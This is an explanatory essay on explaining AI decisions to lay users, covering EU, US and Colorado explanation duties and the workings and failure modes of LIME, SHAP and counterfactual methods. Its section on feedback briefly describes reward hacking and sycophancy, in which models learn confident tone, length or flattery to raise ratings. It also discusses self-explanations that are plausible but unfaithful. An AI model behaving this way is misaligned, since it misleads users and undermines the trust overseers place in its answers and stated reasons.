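# Explaining AI Decisions to Lay Users and Tuning AI Systems on Their Feedback

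## Explanations and feedback: the basic ideas

Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to explain, in terms people can understand, why an AI system produced a particular output. It matters wherever banks, employers or public bodies use statistical models to make decisions about people, and it now extends to chatbots, whose users can ask for a reason. Users also give feedback when they rate answers, complain, correct mistakes, and accept or discard suggestions, and developers use some of this feedback to adjust their systems.

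People want explanations of AI outputs for different reasons. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her creditworthiness insufficient. The woman, identified in the court's judgment only as CK, wanted to know how the firm had reached that result so that she could dispute the decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that she had a right to an explanation. Chatbot users often want an explanation to help them decide whether to believe an answer. For example, someone might ask whether two medicines are safe together, get a confident answer and ask why. If the reasons don't persuade her, she might press the thumbs-down button, and that feedback may later help train the system.

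### Who is asking

A sales clerk at the phone company, if one saw the score at all, would instead have needed to know whether to follow it in this case and what to tell the customer. An auditor would care little about CK in particular and would ask for records of the data behind the model, its error rate and the groups affected by the errors. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, separates staff, affected people and auditors because each may need a different level of detail. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) points out that their needs can also conflict, since the formality regulators and auditors look for may make an explanation less simple than end users want.

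CK and the chatbot user are both lay users, meaning people without technical training who use an AI system or are subject to its decisions. The term covers two groups that researchers often separate. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2025), for example, lists "users" and "affected parties" separately, alongside developers, deployers and regulators. A deployer is the organisation that uses an AI system to make or support decisions about people. (The EU's AI Act defines the term more broadly, to cover almost any non-private use.) The phone operator was a deployer even though another firm computed the score. A customer who asks a deployer like this for reasons may find that its staff don't know why the score was low.

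### How a score and a sentence come about

A credit score predicts a person's behaviour from facts about them. In CK's case, an expert appointed by a Vienna court listed what someone would need to retrace her score: the personal data behind each factor (date of birth, address, sex and so on), the value she received for each factor, the ranges of data that receive the same value, and the formula that combines the factors.

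For example, an imaginary lender gives an applicant 20 points for her income band and 10 for two years at the same address, and subtracts 15 for a missed payment. Her total is 15, and the lender requires 25, so it refuses her. The refusal depends on both her score and the threshold, which somebody chose.

Many real models are much harder to follow. An algorithm finds the values by fitting them to records of past customers, and the inputs interact, so a missed payment may count heavily against one applicant and hardly at all against another. A modern machine-learning system can contain millions of interlinked variables, as Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) note in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, and it is extremely hard to convey their state to a layperson in a usable form.

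A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It splits the conversation so far into tokens, calculates a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. When the user asks "why?", the model runs the same process on a longer text, which now includes its first answer and the user's question. The reasons it gives are therefore a new output. They may describe what led to the first answer, but nothing in the process guarantees that they do.

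Many chatbots also write intermediate text, which researchers call the chain of thought, before they answer. This text is part of the input from which the model calculates its answer, so it can affect the answer, unlike reasons given afterwards. Only testing can show whether it did so in a given case and whether it mentions everything that affected the answer.

### What counts as an explanation

An explanation of one decision covers a single output, such as CK's score, while a description of a whole system covers its general behaviour or how its makers built and checked it. The ICO draws a similar line between "outcome-based" explanations and "process-based" ones, which concern good governance in design and use. A firm can publish a good account of its processes without helping CK understand her refusal.

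Explanations of single decisions come in several forms. Feature attribution shows how much each input raised or lowered the output. For the invented applicant, income adds 20 points, address adds 10, and the missed payment subtracts 15. A counterfactual explanation names a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a person who learns that the lender refused her because her income was £30,000, and that with £45,000 she would have got the loan. They define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that certain variables had certain values and led to one score, and that other values would have led to a different score if all remaining variables had stayed the same. Ideally the change is as small as possible, though they think several different counterfactuals will often help more than the single closest one. The invented applicant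 has at least two, since she reaches 30 points without the missed payment, or exactly 25 with an income band worth 30 instead of 20.

Here both kinds of explanation follow directly from the formula. With a more complicated model they don't, so developers use a post-hoc explanation, which they produce after the decision with a method separate from the computation that made it. Some methods change the inputs and observe how the output changes. Others fit a simple model that approximates the complicated one for cases close to the one being explained. Because these methods are separate from the model, they can work on models that nobody designed to be understandable, but their explanations may not match how the model made the decision.

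An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what caused the output. It is plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing the two is dangerous. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst combination, since the judge will act on it. The mismatch in CK's case was easier to see. According to the Vienna court, the information she received showed very good credit standing, while the profiling had treated her as not creditworthy. If the firm had instead sent her a plausible reason that played no part in the score, she would have had no contradiction to point to.

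Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who knew the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Checking whether people make better decisions with explanations than without does not test faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and do better at their task, though they could not learn from the highlights how the system reached its answer. Usefulness is thus a third quality, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats it as separate from the other two. All explanations simplify, so faithfulness is a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn"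 and prefer to ask when an explanation is faithful enough for a given use.

### What people want explanations for

Wachter and colleagues propose that an explanation should help the person affected by a decision understand why it was made, give them grounds for contesting it, and show them what would have to change for a better result in future. Explanations can also help people decide how far to rely on the system and check for errors, since a person who knows which data were used may spot that some of them are wrong.

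An explanation that serves one of these aims can fail another. Suppose the missed payment in the invented applicant's file belongs to a stranger with the same name. "With a higher income you would have got the loan" is still true of the formula, and would be good advice to someone planning for next year, but it leads this applicant to try to earn more when she should be disputing her file. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, therefore separate recourse, which aims at a future decision, from contestability, which aims at a past one. They define contestability as providing enough information for the person to demand that the decision be revoked. They distinguish both from justification, which concerns whether anyone should be using the model at all. Developers and deployers are responsible for showing that a model is reliable, and experts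 can check it. When a decision is contested, however, the person who was refused has to find the error, and she is usually the one least equipped to do so.

A chatbot user usually has no decision to contest, but she must choose what to do with the answer she gets. For people who make decisions with an AI system's help, *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) gives the purpose of explanation as forming appropriate trust. A good explanation should therefore lower a user's confidence in a wrong answer as well as raise it in a right one. Over-reliance means following a system's advice when it is wrong. Ignoring good advice is also a mistake, and an explanation that merely made people more suspicious of everything would reduce over-reliance but lead them to ignore good advice more often.

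### Feedback and the reward signal

Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-down or a star rating. Implicit feedback is a judgement that developers infer from what the user does or says next, such as keeping a suggested line of code or asking the same question again in different words. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses a scheme with five types of feedback found in ordinary conversation: praise, rephrasing the request, saying that the answer was wrong, saying so and supplying the correction, and asking for missing information. One of its examples is "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" Even the blunt remarks count as implicit, because the user is talking to the chatbot to get something done and hasn't been asked for a rating.

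Developers have a strong reason to want implicit signals because users rarely give explicit feedback, as Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) observe in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*. They record mouse movements and use webcams to track where people look.

To train a system on feedback, developers turn the feedback into a reward signal, a number assigned to each output during training, and adjust the system to increase it. A large language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which determine the probabilities it assigns to the next token. The model writes an answer, the answer receives a reward, and an algorithm changes the parameters slightly to make highly rewarded answers more probable and poorly rewarded ones less probable. After many repetitions, the model behaves differently for everyone, including people who never gave feedback.

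The number can come directly from the votes, with plus one for a thumbs-up and minus one for a thumbs-down. But most answers never get a vote, so developers often train a second model, the reward model, on answers that people have compared or rated. It learns to predict which text people would prefer and can then score any answer. This kind of training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Instead of a reward model or a person, developers can also use an LLM judge, a language model that grades language models' outputs.

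Pressing thumbs-down has no immediate effect, and the company may never use the vote. By contrast, if CK's objection succeeds, the scoring firm may have to correct her data or her result, but the formula stays the same unless the firm decides to retrain it.

A vote also doesn't record the user's reason for it. The user who asked about medicines may have pressed the button because the answer was false, because it was curt, or because she had hoped for a different one, and the training algorithm gets the same minus one in each case. This leaves room for reward hacking, or raising the reward signal without doing what its designers meant it to measure. *RewardExplainer* (2026) lists several shortcuts, including unnecessary length, formatting, prestige language, a confident tone and validation of the user. A model can learn these shortcuts without intending to. If raters tend to prefer confident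 answers, training makes confidence more likely in both right and wrong answers. Sycophancy, which is agreeing with or praising the user when the situation calls for correction or doubt, can arise in the same way because people often like to hear that they are right.

Feedback can also change a system without retraining. In an A/B test, a company randomly gives each user one of two versions and compares how the groups react. It can then use the result to choose which version everyone gets.

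### Where the two halves meet

Users judge a chatbot's reasons as well as its answers. A persuasive explanation can earn a thumbs-up for a wrong answer, and training on that vote rewards both the answer and the manner of explaining it. If Jacovi and Goldberg are right that readers can only assess plausibility, votes contain no direct information about faithfulness, and developers who want faithful explanations must measure and reward faithfulness separately. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that the objectives of RLHF could conflict with faithful self-explanation. This is a conjecture about incentives, and explanations might also make votes more informative, because reasons that expose a mistake allow users to vote the answer down for it.

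Settling such questions takes several kinds of evidence. Legal texts and rulings establish what a deployer owes the person affected by a decision, but not whether that person receives it or can use it. Mathematical analysis can prove that an explanation method must have, or cannot have, a certain property, provided the proof's assumptions hold. The most direct evidence on faithfulness comes from tests on the models themselves, in which researchers change the input and check whether the stated reasons change in line with the output. These tests do not involve users, so they cannot show how an explanation affects people. Researchers study that through experiments in which some people get an explanation and others do not, usually on tasks with little at stake. Surveys record what people want and what they believe they understand, and field checks record what they actually receive.

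Developers' reports are the main source of evidence about feedback in systems with millions of users, but the companies choose what to publish. Conversation logs preserve what users wrote, and we have to guess what they thought. A documented failure can prove that something is possible and show how it happened, but not how common it is.

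## Legal texts and rulings: what must be explained

An Austrian court found in CK's favour in October 2019, but the Court of Justice of the EU did not rule on what the scoring firm had to tell her until February 2025. In between, the parties argued over what a few words in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, meant. EU and Colorado lawmakers have also written their own duties to explain decisions. The laws differ in who must explain a decision and in how much of it a machine must make before that duty applies.

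### The GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

CK's claim rested on two articles. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, it must at least let the person express their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

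Article 15(1)(h) is part of the right of access, which lets people ask what data an organisation holds on them. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, must tell anyone who asks whether it uses automated decision-making of this kind. If it does, it must give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and likely consequences for them.

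Neither article contains the word "explanation". It appears in recital 71, one of the introductory passages that help interpret an EU law but are not binding on their own. It was therefore possible to argue that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation.

It was also unclear who makes the decision when one firm computes a score and another refuses the customer. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled this in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court ruled that scoring is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on the score to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, Dun & Bradstreet could have replied that it hadn't decided anything, and the phone operator could have replied that it didn't know the formula.

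The phrase "draws strongly" is still open to interpretation. Article 22 probably still applies if a clerk always follows the score, but it might not if a lender's staff really weigh the score against other evidence.

### What Dun & Bradstreet owed CK

CK first complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the firm to give her meaningful information about the logic. The firm went to the Federal Administrative Court and claimed that a trade secret excused it from telling her more than it already had. The court held that the firm had infringed Article 15(1)(h), or had at least failed to explain properly why it could not provide the information.

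That decision became final, but the firm sent CK nothing further. When she asked the City Council of Vienna to enforce it, the council refused, saying the firm had already done enough. She then sued in the Vienna administrative court. To work out exactly what it should force the firm to do, the court appointed the expert who listed what someone would need to retrace her score. The expert also wanted the firm to provide a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the account.

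In February 2022 the Vienna court asked the EU Court of Justice what the information must contain to count as "meaningful", and whether it must be full enough for the person to contest the decision effectively. It also asked whether the person must be able to verify that the decision rested on what the firm told them, and what should happen if the firm's answer included trade secrets or other people's data.

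The Court of Justice of the European Union first compared language versions of Article 15(1)(h). The word for "meaningful" suggests "useful" in Dutch and Portuguese, "relevant" in Romanian, and "important" in Spanish and Polish. The court treated these senses as complementary and concluded that the wording covers all relevant information about the procedure and principles by which a machine uses personal data to reach a result. It then considered Article 12, which requires controllers to communicate in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. Finally, it considered the purpose of the right. People who don't understand the reasons for an automated decision cannot properly contest it, so Article 15(1)(h) must give them "a genuine right to an explanation".

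The explanation has to cover the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to obtain the specific result, so a general account of how credit scoring works would fall short. CK must be able to understand which of her data went into the decision. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the judgment, adds that she must also be able to understand how the firm used them. The complexity of the operations does not excuse a firm from explaining them.

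The Court held that neither a complex formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation, so sending CK only the formula would not be enough. This departs from the Vienna expert, who had listed the formula as minimum information, but the Court did not forbid firms to add it to a readable account.

A vague summary is not enough either. Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the Federal Administrative Court found that this did not let her understand how the firm had predicted her behaviour. The Court of Justice went further because the good score the firm had reported to her did not match the refusal. If the firm's actual profile of CK differed from the one it described, the firm has to explain the difference and how it reached the actual result.

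The judges suggested an option between the formula and the summary: the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the firm to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, and firms will like it because it reveals little of the model. But it may not help her find an error, as Huang and Grote's distinction between recourse and contestability implies. That is partly why her separate right under the GDPR to see the data matters. The Court said she should use that right to check that the data are correct.

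The Court of Justice responded less fully to the request for a way to verify the explanation. The Vienna judges had warned that if CK could not check what the firm told her, any controller could supply false information and the right would be worthless. The Court replied that the explanation must describe what the firm "actually applied", but it did not adopt the expert's list of other scores or require that the person be able to test the explanation herself. A false explanation therefore breaks the law, but the person who receives it may be unable to tell that it is false.

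A firm can no longer refuse to explain a decision simply by citing trade secrets. Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, wherever it would compromise a business secret, and the Court held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion. A controller that believes an answer would expose trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. A judge may therefore examine a formula that CK never sees. This gives her less than reading it herself would, but the judge can compare the firm's account with the real calculation.

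The Court of Justice interprets EU law and leaves the dispute itself to the national court, so the judgment did not end CK's case. But twelve days later, the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service providers that it would apply the ruling from then on. It told firms to expect a high standard. A general description of their scoring would probably not be enough, the answer had to address the individual's own case, and the authority could fine firms that did not comply.

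### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right applies only when a machine has made the decision alone, or nearly so. In many cases, an official or a recruiter reads the output and then decides. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of these cases, subject to several conditions set out in its text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page.

- **Who may ask.** Any affected person may ask, if the decision has legal effects or similarly significant ones and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Her own view of the harm counts here, which makes this condition easier to meet than it first looks.
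- **Which systems.** The decision must rest on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. The annex includes systems for sorting job applicants, marking students, assessing creditworthiness and deciding on public benefits. Article 86 leaves out the annex's second point, which concerns critical infrastructure.
- **Who must answer.** The deployer has to, even if it bought the system from someone else. CK would turn to the phone operator under this article, whereas under the GDPR she pursued the scoring firm.
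- **What the answer must contain.** The deployer owes "clear and meaningful explanations" of two things: the "role of the AI system" in how it reached the decision, and the decision's "main elements".
- **When the right gives way.** EU law, or national law that complies with it, can make exceptions. The article also applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right elsewhere.

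The "role of the AI system" presumably means how the organisation used the output. Suppose an employer's software ranks 400 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 30 files. To describe the system's role honestly, the employer would have to tell the applicant ranked 31st that no human had read her application. The "main elements of the decision" are less clear. They could be the employer's stated grounds, such as too little experience, or they could also include what lowered her position in the ranking. The article does not mention the "logic involved", and a deployer that wants to disclose little will prefer the first reading.

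It is also unclear whether anyone can use the Article 86 right yet. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 was generally due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, then postponed the high-risk duties in Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. But Article 86 is in Chapter IX, among the remedies, and the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 gives no separate date in the article. If the postponement covers only Chapter III, the right has applied since 2 August 2026, sixteen months before the duties it depends on take effect.

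A deployer could answer that the right in Article 86 covers only "high-risk" systems, and that Article 6, which sets out which systems are high-risk, is in Chapter III. If the delay includes Article 6, the law may not yet treat any system as high-risk, and the right would then cover nothing. Chapter III also contains the duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them, and the maker's duty to give deployers usable instructions. Until those duties apply, an applicant may not know that she has anything to ask about, and the deployer may not have the answer. For someone refused before December 2027, Article 86 is therefore an uncertain basis for demanding an explanation, and the GDPR is a safer one where it applies.

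### Is the right too narrow?

The European Consumer Organisation, BEUC, which represents more than 40 national consumer groups, campaigned for Article 86 and worries that it will become a formality. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) calls for official guidelines to prevent this. BEUC wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. Article 86 sets no deadline, but BEUC wants a deployer that thinks it owes no explanation to have to give a reasoned refusal within a short, fixed time. A consumer whose answer suggests a breach should then be able to take it to a market surveillance authority under Article 85 of the Act.

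This last demand greatly expands the right. BEUC wants the explanation to let consumers spot infringements of the Act, such as missing human oversight, biased data or inadequate validation. It argues that a right to complain is of little use to someone who doesn't know what went wrong. This argument is persuasive up to a point, and the Court of Justice reasoned similarly when it derived the content of CK's explanation from her right to contest the decision.

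BEUC overstates the similarity between the AI Act and the GDPR when it argues that the Act uses "the same wording", so that the *Dun & Bradstreet* standard carries over. Both texts use the word "meaningful", but the GDPR applies it to the logic involved, and Article 86 applies it to the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A court could still read them together, since both serve people who need to challenge a decision, but that would be a generous interpretation of the Act. Incentives are also a problem, because the deployer writes the explanation, and a deployer that skipped validation is unlikely to disclose this.

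The clause on overlap narrows the right further. BEUC itself reads it to mean that Article 86 does not apply wherever the GDPR explanation does. The words "to the extent" may let a person use Article 86 for whatever the GDPR leaves out. Either way, Article 86 is mainly useful for decisions in which a human had a real part. A person who asks for an explanation would first have to know how much the human did, which is one of the things she is trying to find out.

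### Reasons for credit refusals in the United States

For decades, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a loan officer or a model made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the federal rule that implements it, a creditor must notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The notice must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Failing to reach a qualifying score isn't a specific enough reason. The imaginary applicant with 15 points out of a required 25 would need to be given a reason such as "missed payment" rather than "insufficient points".

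Such a notice gives her more information about the grounds of the refusal than Article 86 clearly guarantees, and she doesn't need to know any data protection law to receive it. But the lender doesn't have to tell her that a model was involved, what sort it was or how it treated the missed payment. The duty also applies only to credit, so it would not help a rejected job applicant.

### Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189

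Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed a new AI law on 14 May 2026, replacing a 2024 act that never took effect. According to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), legislators dropped the earlier act's duty of reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and its annual impact assessments, and kept or added duties tied more closely to individual decisions.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that processes personal data and produces an output, such as a score or ranking, for use in decisions about individuals. Its duties apply when the output "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Consequential decisions are those about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care, and essential government services. The duties can apply even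 when a human makes the final decision.

If the result is adverse, the deployer has 30 days to send the consumer a plain-language description of the decision and the technology's role in it. The deployer must also explain the consumer's rights and provide a simple way to request more information, including the system's name, version and developer and the types and sources of personal data used. The deployer must provide these details only to the extent that the developer supplied them, but the developer has a separate duty to supply what the deployer needs.

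The consumer can then ask for instructions on correcting wrong data and for a human to reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have authority to overturn the result, and must look at the primary evidence rather than simply defer to the system. But the deployer has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the right of correction does not cover opinions, predictions or scores. CK could use that right to correct a wrong address, but not the conclusion that she wouldn't pay.

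The statute requires an account of the technology's role but does not explicitly require reasons. The state's Department of Law tried to close this gap in its draft rules. National Law Review's *Colorado Unveils New Proposed Rules Implementing Revamped AI Act* (2026) reports that the August proposal would have required deployers to state the principal reasons "with specificity". A deployer that could not accurately explain those reasons would have been out of compliance, even if its model was too opaque to explain. The department revised the draft in October and adopted final rules on 19 November. The August wording shows what the drafters intended, but only the adopted text will be binding.

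According to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), a firm that declines human review as commercially unreasonable must support that claim with specific evidence. Lenders can use their federal refusal notice to meet the state duty if it also contains the information Colorado requires. The combined notice would tell the applicant the main reasons for the refusal and the model's role in the decision without her having to ask.

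Several groups are exempt from most of these requirements. Hospitals and other bodies under the federal health privacy law have to give patients little more than a general notice that they use advanced technologies, except in hiring and in decisions on financial assistance. Insurers already subject to a separate Colorado statute on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the department does not think the law applies to state and local governments, although the law lists essential government services. The department only encourages those governments to follow it.

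The law also does not cover a general chatbot if nobody markets or intends it for consequential decisions and its terms of use forbid using it for them. The person asking whether two medicines are safe together therefore has no right to an explanation under this law. She would struggle to claim one under the European texts too, because an answer to her question is not ordinarily a decision an organisation has made about her.

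Enforcement is the act's weakest part. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and consumers gain no right to sue under the act. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a firm 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. The act also protects trade secrets more than European law does. A deployer may withhold them if it tells the consumer, and the act has no equivalent of the European procedure in which a court or authority examines the material and decides.

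The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but enforcement may start later. The AI company xAI has challenged it in federal court. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask for an injunction, and that under a court order the attorney general cannot enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on that request. xAI may decide not to file. Unless the court blocks the act, firms would have to comply from January, though for a time they might face no penalty if they don't.

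California has its own rules, and businesses already using such technology must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules apply when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, a narrower condition than Colorado's. According to Mondaq's *California Leads The Way In Consumer-Facing AI Regulation*, businesses must tell consumers beforehand about the technology's inputs, logic and outputs, offer a way to opt out, and answer consumers' requests about how the technology worked in their case.

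| Law | Who must tell whom | What | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The controller (including a scoring firm, after SCHUFA) tells the person the data concern | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | On request, normally within one month |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer of an Annex III system tells the affected person | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No deadline in the article; starting date uncertain |
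| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | The creditor tells the applicant | Specific principal reasons, or her right to ask for them | Within 30 days of a completed application |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | The deployer tells the consumer | The decision, the technology's role, and her rights | Within 30 days of an adverse decision, from 1 January 2027 |
| California rules | The business tells the consumer | Inputs, logic, outputs and opt-out; details of her own case if she asks | Before use and on request; compliance by 1 January 2027 |

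### Truth and understanding

All these duties concern what an organisation must send. Surveys and field checks are needed to find out what organisations actually send, if anything. Even a complete and punctual notice may be false. CK could point to a contradiction, and a court was willing to ask about it, but most people will have only the notice. If it gives a missed payment as the reason, they can check whether they missed one, but not whether it made any difference to the model's output.

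A firm may not know whether the reasons it gives for a decision are accurate. If its model is complicated, the firm will probably take those reasons from a post-hoc method such as feature attribution, and legislators cannot make such a method faithful to the model by requiring accurate reasons. Whether the method can meet that requirement is partly a mathematical question.

It is just as hard for a statute to ensure that people understand an explanation. Judges and regulators decide whether a document is "intelligible", "clear and meaningful" or in "plain language", usually with help from lawyers and experts. Article 15(1)(h), Article 86 and the Colorado act do not require anyone to test an explanation on the kind of person who will receive it. A notice could therefore satisfy a regulator and still leave its reader unable to tell whether to dispute the decision.

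## Mathematical analysis: how explanation methods work and where they fail

The most prominent post-hoc methods include LIME, SHAP and counterfactual search. Each feeds altered inputs into the model and builds an explanation from the resulting scores.

The additive scorecard from the first section is too easy a test for these methods, because each input is worth the same number of points to everyone. Suppose another imaginary lender uses this formula:

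$$\text{score} = 20 + 30\cdot I\cdot A + 20\cdot T$$

*I* is 1 if the applicant has a sufficient income, *A* is 1 if she has no arrears, and *T* is 1 if she has lived at one address for a long time. Otherwise each is 0. The lender approves anyone with at least 55 points. Because the formula multiplies *I* by *A*, the applicant gets 30 points for sufficient income and no arrears only if she has both.

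The applicant has a low income, arrears and a long-standing address, so she scores 40 and the lender refuses her. Of the eight possible profiles, only the one with all three advantages passes, with 70 points.

### LIME: a simple model fitted near one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", in *Why Should I Trust You?*. They reasoned that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply for applicants similar to a given one.

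LIME creates many variations on her data and has the model score each one. It gives more weight to variations that resemble her closely, then fits a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum with few terms. In symbols, it looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

Here *f* is the lender's model, *x* is the applicant and *z* is any one of the variations. The weight $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$ shrinks as the distance *D* between *z* and the applicant grows, and σ sets how quickly it shrinks. The last term, Ω, penalises long explanations. The applicant would see the weights in *g*.

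The variations closest to the refused applicant each change a single input. Her score stays at 40 if only her income rises or if she only clears her arrears, and it falls to 20 if she only loses her long-standing address. The linear model 20 + 20·*T* fits these scores exactly, so LIME would list one factor, her address, worth +20 in her favour. This is accurate for these variations, but it doesn't explain why the lender refused her.

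Widening the neighbourhood changes the weights LIME gives. If the fit covers all eight profiles but counts a profile half as much for every input that differs from hers, income and arrears get a weight of 10 each. If all eight profiles count equally, income and arrears get 15 each. The person running LIME chooses the width, and the lender's formula doesn't determine which width is right.

Ribeiro and colleagues knew that a linear explanation may not be faithful if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case. They suggested measuring how well *g* fits the variations and showing users the result. In this example, users would get no warning from this measure, because the narrow fit has zero error even though it leaves out both reasons for the refusal.

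With more inputs, LIME has to sample variations at random, so running it twice on the same applicant can produce two different lists. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this uncertainty.

### SHAP: dividing a difference among the inputs

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings fairly among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP, an explanation method based on this value. In SHAP, the inputs are the team members, and the amount divided among them is the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score.

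To calculate the shares, start with the reference person and replace her values with the applicant's, one input at a time. Record how much the score changes at each step. Then repeat this for every possible order of the inputs and average the results. The formula for the share of input *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where *n* is the number of inputs and *S* runs over every set of inputs that leaves out *i*. The value *v*(*S*) is the score when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*.

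The reference here is an approved person with all three advantages and 70 points. Whichever of income and arrears changes first lowers the score from 70 to 40, and the other then makes no further difference. Each therefore lowers the score by 30 points in half the orders and by 0 in the other half, so each gets −15. The address gets 0 because both people have the same one.

The applicant is 15 points short of approval. If she reads that her income lowered her score by 15 points, she could easily conclude that a better-paid job would be enough. But if she got one and reapplied, she would still score 40.

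If the reference is instead a person with a low income, no arrears and a long-standing address, that person also scores 40, so there is no difference to divide and every share is 0. In practice, SHAP software usually compares the applicant with a sample of people from the data. If all eight profiles were equally common, the average score would be 37.5, and her shares would be −3.75 for income, −3.75 for arrears and +10 for her address. These add up to +2.5, which explains why she scored slightly above average, whereas she had asked why the lender refused her.

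Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only shares of this additive kind with three properties. The shares account for the model's output exactly, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. LIME's usual settings can violate the first and third properties, so the theorem is an argument for SHAP. But the theorem applies only after someone has decided what an "absent" input means, and that decision determined whether the result was −15 or 0.

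Exact calculation also becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Three inputs have eight subsets and 30 have more than a billion, so software that works with any model estimates the shares from a sample. *The Query Channel* (2026) treats this sampling as a communication channel with limited capacity. If the explanation contains more information than the altered inputs can carry, no method that relies on them can recover it reliably, even when a short, correct explanation exists.

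### Counterfactuals: searching for another outcome

Wachter and colleagues also gave a procedure for finding the counterfactuals they proposed. Training a model normally means holding the data fixed and adjusting the model. Their search holds the model fixed and adjusts the applicant's data, looking for an altered applicant *x′* that solves

$$\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

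The first part pushes the score towards the target *y′*, and the second keeps *x′* close to the real applicant. In practice, the program increases λ step by step until the score is near enough to the target.

It also needs a way to compare different kinds of change, such as £5,000 of income and two missed payments. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that input typically varies across the data and adding the results. This measure tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few inputs, which makes them easier to read.

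The only possible result for the refused applicant is that she would have scored 70 with a sufficient income and no arrears. This is the most useful of the three explanations because she learns from it that both have to change.

The choice of distance measure matters as much here as the width did for LIME. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With a plain distance measure, the search returned a grade average of 8.4, which is impossible on the usual four-point scale, and an exam score of 20.6. After they adjusted the measure for how widely each input varies, the search returned 2.9 and 34.1.

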